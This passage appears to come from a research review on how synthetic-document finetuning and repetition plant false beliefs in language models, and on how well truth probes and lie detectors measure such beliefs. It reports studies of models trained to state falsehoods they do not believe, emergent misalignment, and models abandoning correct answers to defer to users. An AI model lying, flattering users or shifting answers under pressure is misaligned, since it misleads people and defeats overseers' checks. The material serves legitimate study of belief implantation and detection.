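| "Cakes bake at 350°F", after SDF | (0, 2) | 0, false | 2, true |

The standard probe could be trained without using the second number. The adversarial probe's training examples included planted falsehoods, so it had to use that number, and the difference it learned also applied to a claim that wasn't in its training examples.

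In the real experiment, the adversarial probe detected most planted falsehoods, but it missed all the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The test also included true claims planted in the same way, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting synthetic training data. When the researchers left out those true claims, the probe detected more of the false claims about events before the cutoff.

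A probe may be able to distinguish implanted claims from true ones even if the model believes both. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into more interpretable features. Some responded to false statements, some to hypothetical scenarios, and some to words suggesting that something is normal. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than web text does, so the probe may partly have detected how the documents presented the claims. More generally, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject.

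The two probe results are also not directly comparable. The standard probe was used on a 70-billion-weight model with one planted claim, and the adversarial probe on an 8-billion-weight model with 40 planted claims. The smaller model or the larger number of claims could explain some of the gap. The adversarial result is most informative where the probe failed, because the probe was designed to expose falsehoods. If even that search finds no direction that separates a planted event from real ones, linear probing gives no evidence that the model stores the planted event differently.

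### Rereading, variety and paraphrase

The appendix to *Believe It or Not* comes closer than the hockey study to separating repetition from variety. When the models read each document once, planted claims typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. At 10,000 documents, the effects on answers to direct questions were already strong for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. The effects for egregious claims kept growing with more documents.

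The researchers then fixed the amount of training and varied the number of distinct documents, so the model reread smaller collections more often. For the more plausible claims, they could cut the number of documents substantially with little loss of effect. For the claim about skipped code comments, the share of open answers that favoured it fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000. With the training they describe, the model would have read each of those 2,000 documents about 20 times.

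Rereading has an effect in training. About two thousand documents is the lower limit for a claim to take hold when the model reads each one once, but reading the same number about 20 times produced a fairly strong effect even for a claim that is hard to plant. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every test score rose as Llama 3.3 70B made more passes through the same documents. In the formula for separating the two effects, the coefficient for rereading is above zero, and for implausible claims the coefficient for distinct documents seems to be larger.

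The researchers also tested whether using different kinds of document works better than only varying the wording. They kept the total at 40,000 texts and varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At the low end, every text was a paraphrase of the universe context. Paraphrases did about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tests that required the model to use the claim. Wang and colleagues had also found that a million tokens of paraphrase matched a million tokens of documents on Context Comparison, a test that uses direct questions about the claim.

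This may explain part of the hockey result. A model that has read one story in thousands of wordings can repeat it. Reading about the claim in manuals, reports and news items, which connect it with other subjects, helps the model use it when writing an oven program or a maintenance budget. The hockey texts came in several genres, but they were short and there were far fewer of them per fact.

The benefit of variety doesn't seem to depend on whether the sources look trustworthy. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all made no real difference. Consistency and clear statements of the claim mattered much more. Wang and colleagues discovered this partly by accident. They first reported that revising the documents greatly strengthened belief, then found a bug that had kept the universe context from the model writing the first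 drafts. Those drafts sometimes contradicted the claim, and after the researchers fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

Success also depends on the claim. Across the 24 claims, the probability that the model gave the false option before it was trained on the documents predicted success fairly well, explaining around 60% of the variation on most tests. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility were weaker predictors.

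### Documents that announce they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning would stop models from adopting the claims, as it stops the illusory truth effect in people. They added a notice to the top of every document stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts.

Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could understand the notices, since they easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked directly whether they were trustworthy. Either training didn't use that ability, or it strengthened belief in the claim anyway.

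This doesn't fit well with the idea that SDF persuades a model by giving it evidence. A notice that a document is fabricated should remove most of its value as evidence, and the real names in some documents should have added a little. Next-token training offers a simpler explanation, because learning the 450°F claim helps a model predict the rest of the document, even when a notice appears at the top. The resulting state could still be a belief, since people also hold beliefs they didn't get from good evidence. But a model that acquires claims this way may learn a falsehood even when the surrounding text labels it as false.

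### How far the effect spreads

Researchers test generality with questions whose answers the planted claim should affect. A full test of how far the claim's effects spread would also include negations of the related claims in those questions, and unrelated claims to check for general damage. Testing unrelated claims is especially important for small models, which may be less able to limit a change to the relevant subjects.

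The effects of SDF can be narrower than *Believe It or Not* suggests. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in downstream tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did influence a downstream task that measured gender bias.

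The two studies may not conflict. An oven program has to include a baking temperature, but facts about factory farming don't determine what a model should do unless it also cares about animals in a certain way. The conversations and the documents also covered different subjects, so comparing them can't show that the format caused the difference.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, controlled the subject much better. They used Aaron Beck's cognitive model, a theory in psychotherapy which says that a core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They wrote short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with one of six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They then trained ten open models, with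 1.7 to 70 billion weights, on a few hundred reactions from one belief at a time. The reactions rarely named the belief.

To measure how far the trained belief spread, the researchers described a situation and compared the probabilities the model assigned to six replies, one for each belief, averaging over tokens to adjust for their length. On questions about topics not covered in training, such as coping, memory and explanations of events, the trained belief's share of the choices rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

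If the model had learned only a gloomy tone, it should have favoured all three negative beliefs equally, and the trained belief would have made up 33% of gloomy replies. It made up 46% to 52%. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Training on neutral replies to the same situations didn't reproduce the pattern.

The way the researchers presented the sentences affected the spread. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trained belief gained 22.0 percentage points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Attributing the sentences to somebody else weakened the effect without removing it, much as the notices on false documents left most planted claims in place.

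The trained beliefs also changed the models' behavior on unrelated tasks. Models trained on "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as models trained on "capable" ones to reply "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly. The ratio compares two trained models, so it could reflect an increase in one, a decrease in the other, or both. This matters for exposure studies because a model can stop giving the right answer without having learned anything false about the subject of the question.

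It is less clear that the models acquired beliefs about themselves, because their judgements about Sam changed by similar amounts, and so did their judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data. The models may have learned a general way of seeing people, or a kind of speaker to imitate, and applied it to anyone they were asked about.

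## What truth probes respond to besides belief

Truth probes provide some of the best evidence that training on a claim changes more than a model's wording. They classified as true most of the claims that researchers planted through synthetic documents, and in *Social Priors* they scored each model's training claims above the rival claims. But a probe learns any feature that separates the true statements from the false ones in its training set. If that feature is something other than truth, repetition could change the probe's score without changing any belief.

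### Early failures on negated statements

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two kinds of probe on Meta's LLaMA 30B. The first kind, Azaria and Mitchell's, had trouble with negated sentences even after training on some. Before that training, five of the six probes did worse than chance on negated sentences. A probe that reliably does worse than chance must be detecting something, and these may have detected which words belong together, whether or not the sentence denied the connection.

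They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. Their linear probes reached a very low loss, between 0.002 and 0.004, but were only 53% to 56% accurate. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the ends of a probe's axis can be swapped if it scores below that. At two of the three layers tested, more complex probes had learned to detect negation. They gave sentences containing "not" one value and sentences without it the opposite value, which produces a low loss whether or not the sentences are true.

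*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that later probes on more capable models handle negation much better, so these failures are partly of historical interest. But Levinstein and Herrmann's broader worry still applies. The truths that researchers can label with confidence are mostly ones people already believe, so a probe could be detecting common belief rather than truth.

Removing the labels doesn't solve the problem. For any statement *x* and any property *P*, such as being commonly believed, the rules of probability guarantee that

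Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as coherent as a probe for "true".

This is a particular problem for studies of repetition, because true claims tend to appear more often than false ones in ordinary training data, and repetition raises a claim's frequency. A probe that partly detects frequency would score a claim higher after every round of exposure, whether or not the model had started to treat it as true.

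### Sentences that should make no difference

Experiments that put a claim in a prompt also surround it with other text, and that text alone can affect a probe. Schouten and colleagues measured this effect by placing sentences before a conclusion and recording the probability that a probe assigned to the conclusion. In one item, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The supporting sentences state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, and the conclusion is that "December" is the right answer. A second data set uses descriptions of pictures that the model can't see.

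The researchers then described the supporting sentences as incorrect, replaced them with unrelated sentences, or replaced their characters with random ones. The table shows results for the difference-of-averages probe on Llama 2 7B, at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The last two columns give the typical size of the shift from irrelevant text, relative to the shift from the real sentences.

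| Data, and whether the probe's training included supporting sentences | No support | Support, called correct | Support, called incorrect | Unrelated sentences | Random characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions, not included | 49% | 71% | 54% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Science questions, included | 50% | 86% | 52% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Pictures, not included | 50% | 60% | 61% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
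| Pictures, included | 51% | 86% | 79% | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Supporting sentences raised the probability the probes gave, and contradicting sentences lowered it to between 16% and 39%. Calling the support incorrect removed most of its effect for science questions. But for pictures, the probe trained on conclusions alone gave 60% when the support was called correct and 61% when it was called incorrect. That probe was responding to the presence of a related description, whether or not the text endorsed it. In an exposure study, such a probe could give a claim a higher score after repeated debunking.

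Irrelevant text also had a large effect. For the same probe on pictures, random characters moved the conclusion's score about as much as the real description did. These figures don't account for direction, so the shifts might cancel out across many statements, but not in a study that follows one claim. Training the probe on examples with supporting sentences reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and the larger Llama 2 13B was not consistently better.

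Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was accurate but unaffected by the preceding sentences. They also compared two versions of OLMo 7B, an open model. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own assessment. A higher probe score for a claim that appears twenty times in the prompt may therefore mean that the model is treating the claim as true only during the conversation.

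Their intervention on premises gives more favourable evidence about the directions. When they pushed premises towards falsity in Llama 2 13B, conclusions that followed from the premises became less probable and those that conflicted with them became more probable. A direction that only made all later statements look truer or falser would not have produced these opposite effects. The largest change was about ten percentage points, and the direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the others.

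### Personas and beliefs that come from training

Researchers usually validate probes on statements the model reads without playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The test used 8,916 in-character responses, which people reviewed. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt.

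When the same character gives both the true and the false answers, a probe has to separate them by truth, which makes this the informative comparison. If the false answers all come from a conspiracy theorist and the true ones from an ordinary assistant, the probe can separate them by detecting the character. An exposure study has the same problem if it compares statements after a long run of false text with statements after no text.

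A probe that works on prompted falsehoods may not work on beliefs that a model acquired in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to say the opposite of what they believed. He used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs and confirmed that these beliefs carried over to new tasks. He then tested four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier that uses output probabilities, and a language model that judges the written reasoning.

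Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had told or tempted the models to lie. On the 13 trained models, the probes and the probability classifier did much worse. Only the judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82% (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Cooney attributes the judge's result partly to how he selected the models, since he could only verify beliefs that showed up in written reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

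Lie detection differs somewhat from the task in an exposure study. In Cooney's models, statements and beliefs differed, whereas researchers who implant a claim hope the two will agree. But both kinds of study need a probe that can detect beliefs created by recent training, and good performance on prompted models is weak evidence that a probe can do this.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

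Many exposure studies use invented claims, which a model has no reason to accept or reject beforehand. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) examined how such claims affect truth probes. The first version, from November 2025, covered 16 open models, and the current version covers 21. Dies's work with Fitelson on graded belief stability is a separate project.

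The researchers used statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some were true, some were false, and two other kinds had no truth value in the real world. Fictional statements mention things that models have probably read about, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements use randomly generated names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers searched the web to check that these names were unused. One set of synthetic names copies the letter patterns of real names and another copies those of fictional names, so differences between the kinds of statement are less likely to be due to spelling.

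They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Next, they changed the labels so that one kind of invented statement also counted as true, and trained the probe again on the same activations. Finally, they measured the share of real truths that the first probe accepted and the second rejected, which they call the retraction rate.

For example, if the first probe accepts 200 true statements about cities and the second rejects 3 of them, the retraction rate is 1.5%. Both probes read the same unchanged model, so a retraction here is a change in the probe's boundary, not in what the model takes to be true. The rate measures how sensitive that boundary is to the definition of "true".

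The median rates across models were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for word definitions. Synthetic statements often moved the boundary more than fictional ones, particularly in medicine and word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, arguing that a model represents a fictional place like Bikini Bottom fairly stably but has little basis for representing a synthetic one like Norminsk. The models' token probabilities were higher for fictional names than for synthetic ones, which supports the idea that the two kinds differ in familiarity.

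The labels may also explain why the synthetic conditions moved the boundary more, because those conditions required a more arbitrary distinction. When the researchers counted one set of synthetic statements as true, they kept the other set in the "not true" group, so the new probe had to separate Norminsk from equally meaningless names with different spelling. When they counted the fictional statements as true, all the synthetic ones stayed in the "not true" group, so the probe could separate the two by how familiar they were. Treating both synthetic sets as true at once would be a fairer comparison.

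Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the test with prompts. They gave the models 100 statements of one kind, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of previously accepted truths that the models no longer called true.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
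| Synthetic, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Internal stability didn't predict stable answers here. For cities, the retrained probes still accepted over 98% of the true statements, but the models stopped calling about half of them true after reading synthetic statements. Dies and colleagues call the two sets of results qualitatively aligned because synthetic statements tended to cause at least as many retractions as other conditions in both. This agreement is only about which condition causes more retractions and doesn't extend to how stable any given statement is.

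Relabelling changes the probe but not the activations, while a prompt changes the activations. A direct test would apply the original probe to activations recorded after the 100 statements. If the probe still classified true statements as true even though the model had just refused to call them true, the prompt would have changed the model's answers without changing the signal that the probe measures.

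The changed answers may not reflect doubt about geography either. After a hundred lines about places that don't exist, a model might naturally guess "neither true nor false" for the next item, which the researchers counted as a retraction. After synthetic statements, models also tended to accept fewer of the truths they had initially rejected. We would expect both more retractions and fewer new acceptances if the models simply became less willing to answer "true".

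The retractions were unevenly spread and often involved obscure words such as "nard", technical terms, or borderline cases such as whether a violin is a string. A control statement therefore needs to be about as obscure and as clear-cut as the repeated claim. If a study compared an obscure claim with a statement about the capital of France, the probe's score for the obscure claim might change more for reasons unrelated to repetition.

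### Replacing "not" with nonsense

The failures on negation prompted methods that build negation into the test. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extended contrast-consistent search by scoring each pair of opposed statements in four versions. In a hockey example, these would be "players hit a puck" and "players do not hit a puck", each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No".

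Their contradiction index is the probability of agreeing with both statements plus the probability of rejecting both:

index = *p*(statement, Yes) × *p*(opposite, Yes) + *p*(statement, No) × *p*(opposite, No)

In an invented example, a probe gives the puck sentence 0.9 with "Yes" and 0.1 with "No". If it gives the negated sentence 0.2 and 0.8, the index is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If it gives the negated sentence 0.8 and 0.2, the index rises to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, because the probe largely accepts both sentences. A probe that always gives 0.5 also scores 0.5, so we can't tell from the index alone whether a probe has learned anything.

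A second measure, polar consistency, tests whether a probe gives "Yes" to a statement the same score as "No" to its opposite. The ideal value is close to zero, and a negative value means the probe scores different statements higher depending on the ending. A probe that always gives 0.5 gets exactly zero, so researchers have to read both measures alongside accuracy.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion weights. In the larger models, rewording the pairs changed the consistency measure by only 0.03 on average and the contradiction measure by 0.07. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32, which suggests that the probes had been using the meaning of the negation.

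The data set strengthens that conclusion. "Not" appears in 53% of one group of statements and 48% of the other, so a probe that only detected the word would hardly separate them. But replacing "not" with "ttt" also garbles the sentence, and Schouten and colleagues showed that garbled text can change a probe's output by itself. Other random strings gave similar results, but they garble the sentence too. Replacing "not" with "indeed" would remove the negation and leave a readable sentence.

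Only 28% of layers in the larger models and 1.6% in the smaller models reached at least 75% accuracy. Even at these layers, the results were moderate. In the larger models, their typical contradiction index was 0.41, the same as for a perfectly symmetrical probe that gave 0.71 to one statement and 0.29 to its opposite.

The statements limit what the method can show about belief. They contrast harmful claims, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with safe ones, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". A probe could separate these by offensiveness or by what a polite speaker would say. The four-way design and the nonsense control would still be useful in an exposure study that applied them to factual claims.

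### Checks for an exposure study

In this invented example, several controls can help separate the causes of a rise in a probe's score. Researchers repeatedly tell a model that Norminsk is in Jamoates, and use the probe to score a set of statements before and after. The model never sees the other statements in the table during exposure.

| Statement | Before | After | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
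| Tokyo is in Japan | +3.5 | +4.0 | 0.5 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | −3.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Eustapor is in Oklanian | −1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Norminsk is not in Jamoates | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (repeated) | −1.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 |

The ordinary statements about Tokyo and Hanoi show that half a point of the claim's 3-point rise is a general shift. Researchers who looked only at the last row might attribute the whole rise to repetition and conclude that the model now treated the claim as true. The ordinary statements need to include both true and false ones, because if the scores of the true ones rose and those of the false ones fell, the probe's confidence would have increased, which calls for a different correction.

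The claim about Eustapor is unfamiliar and was not repeated, yet its probe score rose by 1.5, one point more than the scores of ordinary statements. The model may now treat strange names as names of real places, or the probe may react differently to unfamiliar names after long exposure. Without this control, the researchers would attribute the extra point to repetition, even though the same increase appears for a claim the model has never read.

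The negated sentence's score rose by 2 points, half a point more than that of the claim about Eustapor. Norminsk and Jamoates have become familiar as a pair, which raises the score of any sentence that contains both. Scoring the negation keeps researchers from mistaking familiarity with a topic for acceptance of a claim about it. They should also score the negation of the Eustapor claim, in case exposure changes how the probe responds to the word "not". If that negation also rose by 1.5 points, the remaining 1 point of the original 3-point rise would be specific to what the repeated text asserted. Researchers could then paraphrase the claim to test how much of that point depends on the exact wording.

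Researchers also have to decide when to train the probe. A probe trained before exposure measures both conditions with the same direction, but exposure during training can change the activations enough that this direction no longer separates true from false. The claim's score might then rise or fall even though the model treats the claim as before. A probe trained after exposure fits the new activations, but this could hide a real change. Using both probes keeps researchers from mistaking a change in the measurement for a change in the model. If the repeated claim's score rises relative to its controls on both probes, the result doesn't depend on when the probe was trained. If it rises only on the old probe, the direction that separates true from false may have moved.

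The later probe's training set must leave out the repeated claims. Dies and colleagues moved a probe's boundary by changing only the labels, so a probe trained on examples that label the Norminsk claim "true" might classify it as true because of the label. When the exposure happens in a prompt, the equivalent of a later probe is one trained on ordinary statements that follow the same long text. Schouten and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe would be less sensitive to irrelevant context, but still somewhat affected by it.

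Cooney's results are a reason to check null results too. A probe that shows no change may be unable to detect beliefs that come from recent training. To test this, researchers can train the same model on new true facts in the same kind of document and confirm that it uses them in varied tasks. If the probe doesn't classify those facts as true either, its null result for the false claim is little evidence that the model doesn't believe the claim.

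A probe may read a signal that the model doesn't rely on, so researchers need a causal test to tell whether it does. For example, they could push the activation for "Norminsk is in Jamoates" towards falsity and ask the model which country's currency a visitor to Norminsk should carry. If the model recommended Jamoatese money before the change but not after it, the signal would affect a decision that doesn't repeat the claim.

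Besides the usual push in a random direction, the test needs a push along a familiarity direction, to check whether the model was relying on having seen the claim before. This direction runs from the average repeated statement to the average unrepeated one, with truth held constant. The repeated set would have to contain both true and false statements to separate truth from familiarity. If removing familiarity changed the advice as much as reducing the truth score did, the researchers would still not know which of the two the model had used.

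## Changed answers without changed belief

A model can assert a falsehood because it is playing a character or deferring to a user, without treating the falsehood as true. To detect this, researchers compare the model's answer with another measurement, such as a truth probe or the model's response to the same argument in a different setting.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Darwin, and five were general types from a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". To control for a general rise in probe scores, they also wrote 120 false statements that the character would have rejected, on the same topics.

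They created the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave biographical details without the character's name.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers that another model had written in character.
- Open Character Training taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character over its own usual ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

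Llama 3.3 70B imitated the character well after fine-tuning. It identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers, and a judge model rated its opinions an average of 87 out of 100 for being in character.

The truth probe's scores hardly changed. The researchers retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and rescaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before. Statements that the character would have accepted and that are still true scored 0.86. If the model had come to treat the falsehoods like those truths, their score would have risen by nearly half a point, about ten times the actual increase.

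They also looked for other signs of a shift in belief. A model that had adopted Darwin's worldview should give lower scores to modern truths he would have denied. It should also stand by his false claims when told "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and rely on those claims when answering related questions.

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers (here, bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B.

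| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned model usually gave up the falsehoods when challenged, but it stood by 65% of the claims that the character accepted and that are still true. The character's manners can't fully explain why the model backed down so often, because a character who politely conceded to experts would have conceded the true claims as well. The model was therefore still separating true claims from false ones, which the character it imitated would not have done.

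The ranking of the other two methods is less certain. The paper also reports the +0.12 for Open Character Training as a difference between the two sets of falsehoods, measured at a different layer from the other methods, so the three rises may not be comparable. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them, the statements whose scores rose most among the 13 kinds tested, whereas the 56% and 82% cover all 13.

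Open Character Training seems to have changed more than the model's style. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Its scores for truths that the character would have rejected also fell on the retrained probe but not on the original one, so this evidence of an internal change depends on which probe is right.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting alone produced little internal change, but the conversation about chakras reversed Gemma's truth margin. The claims that reversed were about the subject of a long conversation, often the model itself, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested separate statements about the world. A model playing a part may keep its general knowledge intact but represent claims about the part differently.

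### The same argument from a user and from a stranger

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models change their answers because of an argument or because of the person making it. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, and collected each model's answer and reasoning. They then rebutted each answer with the reasoning of another model that had answered differently.

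In one version, the user gave the rebuttal in reply to the model's answer. In the other, the model saw the question, its original answer and the rival answer together, and had to judge which answer was more accurate. The table shows how often a model that had been right switched to the wrong answer.

| Model | Rebuttal from the user | Choice as a judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% |
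| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Because the argument is the same in both settings, a model persuaded by its content should also accept it as a judge. When a model accepts the argument from a user but rejects it as a judge, something about the conversation influenced the model as well as the argument's content. For Llama 3.3 70B, that extra influence accounts for about 37 percentage points. GPT-4o mini is the exception, since it was more likely to abandon a right answer as a judge than when talking with a user.

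The user's rebuttal also made models more willing to accept good arguments. On average across the eight models, it raised acceptance of wrong answers from 31% to 45% and of right ones from 56% to 66%. The rebuttal made the models agree more without making them better at telling the two apart, which closer attention to the argument should have done.

Differences in layout, as well as deference, could explain why the two versions give different results. The user's rebuttal comes last, after the model has committed to an answer, while the judge sees both answers at once. To separate deference from the effect of order, researchers could keep the rebuttal last but attribute it to someone outside the conversation. The judge's choice is also only indirect evidence of belief. Models in that role still gave up 31% of their right answers on average, perhaps because a wrong argument persuaded them or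 because they had been unsure from the start.

The wording of a rebuttal mattered even when it contained no argument. When the user said only "The answer should be C" (or whichever letter applied), models adopted the rival answer 84.5% of the time. The rate was 24.1% when a more formal message gave only the letter and asked the model to consider it alongside its earlier analysis. Persuasion by argument can't explain this difference. Some models may have treated the blunt message as an instruction about what to write, in which case their answers would reflect compliance rather than a judgment about the question.

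An exposure study could use the same method. After a model has accepted a repeated claim in conversation, researchers could present the exchange in a new prompt as one between two strangers and ask who is right. If the model now rejects the claim, deference to the user probably explains much of the original change. Both prompts need to include the copies of the claim, because otherwise the new one would remove the exposure as well as the user.

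### Several turns of persuasion

A model's answer to one rebuttal doesn't show how many more it would take to change that answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models up to four persuasive messages on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge (BoolQ), medicine (PubMedQA) and recognising hate speech (LatentHatred). The messages used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, but the main results average over all four strategies, so they don't show the effect of repetition alone.

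After each message, the researchers asked the original question again as a separate yes-or-no item and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They then removed this check from the conversation so it couldn't affect later turns. The table shows the average turn at which the answer changed.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
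| Qwen 2.5-72B | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Some of these averages are above 4, even though there were only four messages, because the researchers recorded a change at the final check as turn 5 and no change as turn 6. The averages therefore reflect both how quickly and how often a model changed its answer. Larger models didn't always resist longer. Qwen 2.5-72B resisted longer than the 7B version on general knowledge but not on hate speech. The study did not include the largest models of its time.

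Huang and colleagues argue that the separate check captures real shifts in belief, not just the wording of a reply. The check does catch a model that politely rejects an argument and then gives the opposite answer. But the persuasive messages are still in the prompt during the check, so a model that is deferring to the user could also defer when answering it.

Another experiment gives better evidence that some of these changes were shallow. Researchers took questions on which models had previously given way and added an instruction to "maintain correct answers even when presented with persuasive arguments". GPT-4o-mini then resisted on 95% of questions, up from 60%, and Mistral 7B on 72%, up from 36%. These models could still give the right answer after reading the arguments, so the arguments had not erased their knowledge of it. However, the instruction might also have made them stick to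 wrong answers. To test this, researchers could give it to models that start out wrong and then show them good arguments.

### What happens when researchers ask for confidence

In people, stating confidence in a view can make it harder to change. Huang and colleagues tested this on models by asking for a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. Average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen 2.5-7B on hate speech, it fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, but for Mistral 7B on general knowledge, it rose by 36 points.

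These figures are hard to interpret because of how the researchers calculated resistance. They counted the questions on which a model went from right to wrong, divided by the total number of questions and subtracted the result from 100%. Questions the model got wrong at the start therefore count as resistance. If a model first gets 60 out of 100 questions right and then switches to a wrong answer on all 60, its resistance is 40%, although it kept none of its right answers. If asking for confidence changes how many questions a model gets right at the start, its resistance can rise or fall even when it is no more or less likely to keep a right answer. Dividing by the number of initially correct answers would fix the problem.

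The scores had some value as a warning. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell over the turns before the change. Models with lower initial confidence tended to change their answers sooner. But a model could have lowered its score because the conversation contained more and more objections, without examining its own belief. To show that the score adds anything, researchers would need to test whether it predicts a change better than the probabilities of "yes" and "no" do.

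### Detecting an injected concept

A model's report of its confidence would be better evidence if the model could inspect its own internal state. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025) presented a test for such access, and Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it in full. Researchers subtract a model's activation for neutral text from its activation for a concept, such as bread, add the difference to the model's activations, and ask whether it notices an injected thought. The text never mentions bread, so in principle the model can answer correctly only if the injection affects its report.

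Lindsey found that models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept, but that the ability was highly unreliable and depended on context. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such controls for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

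The wrong guesses suggest that the models could detect a disturbance without identifying its content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the concept, its mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for bread.

Even the right guesses may not come from introspection, because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to say "bread" whatever it is asked. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model replied, it mentioned the concept much less often. In another version, they made the model say the concept's name before the question. This improved naming more than detection; in Qwen, naming improved by up to 18 points, compared with 11 for detection. The difference is further evidence that the two depend on different processes.

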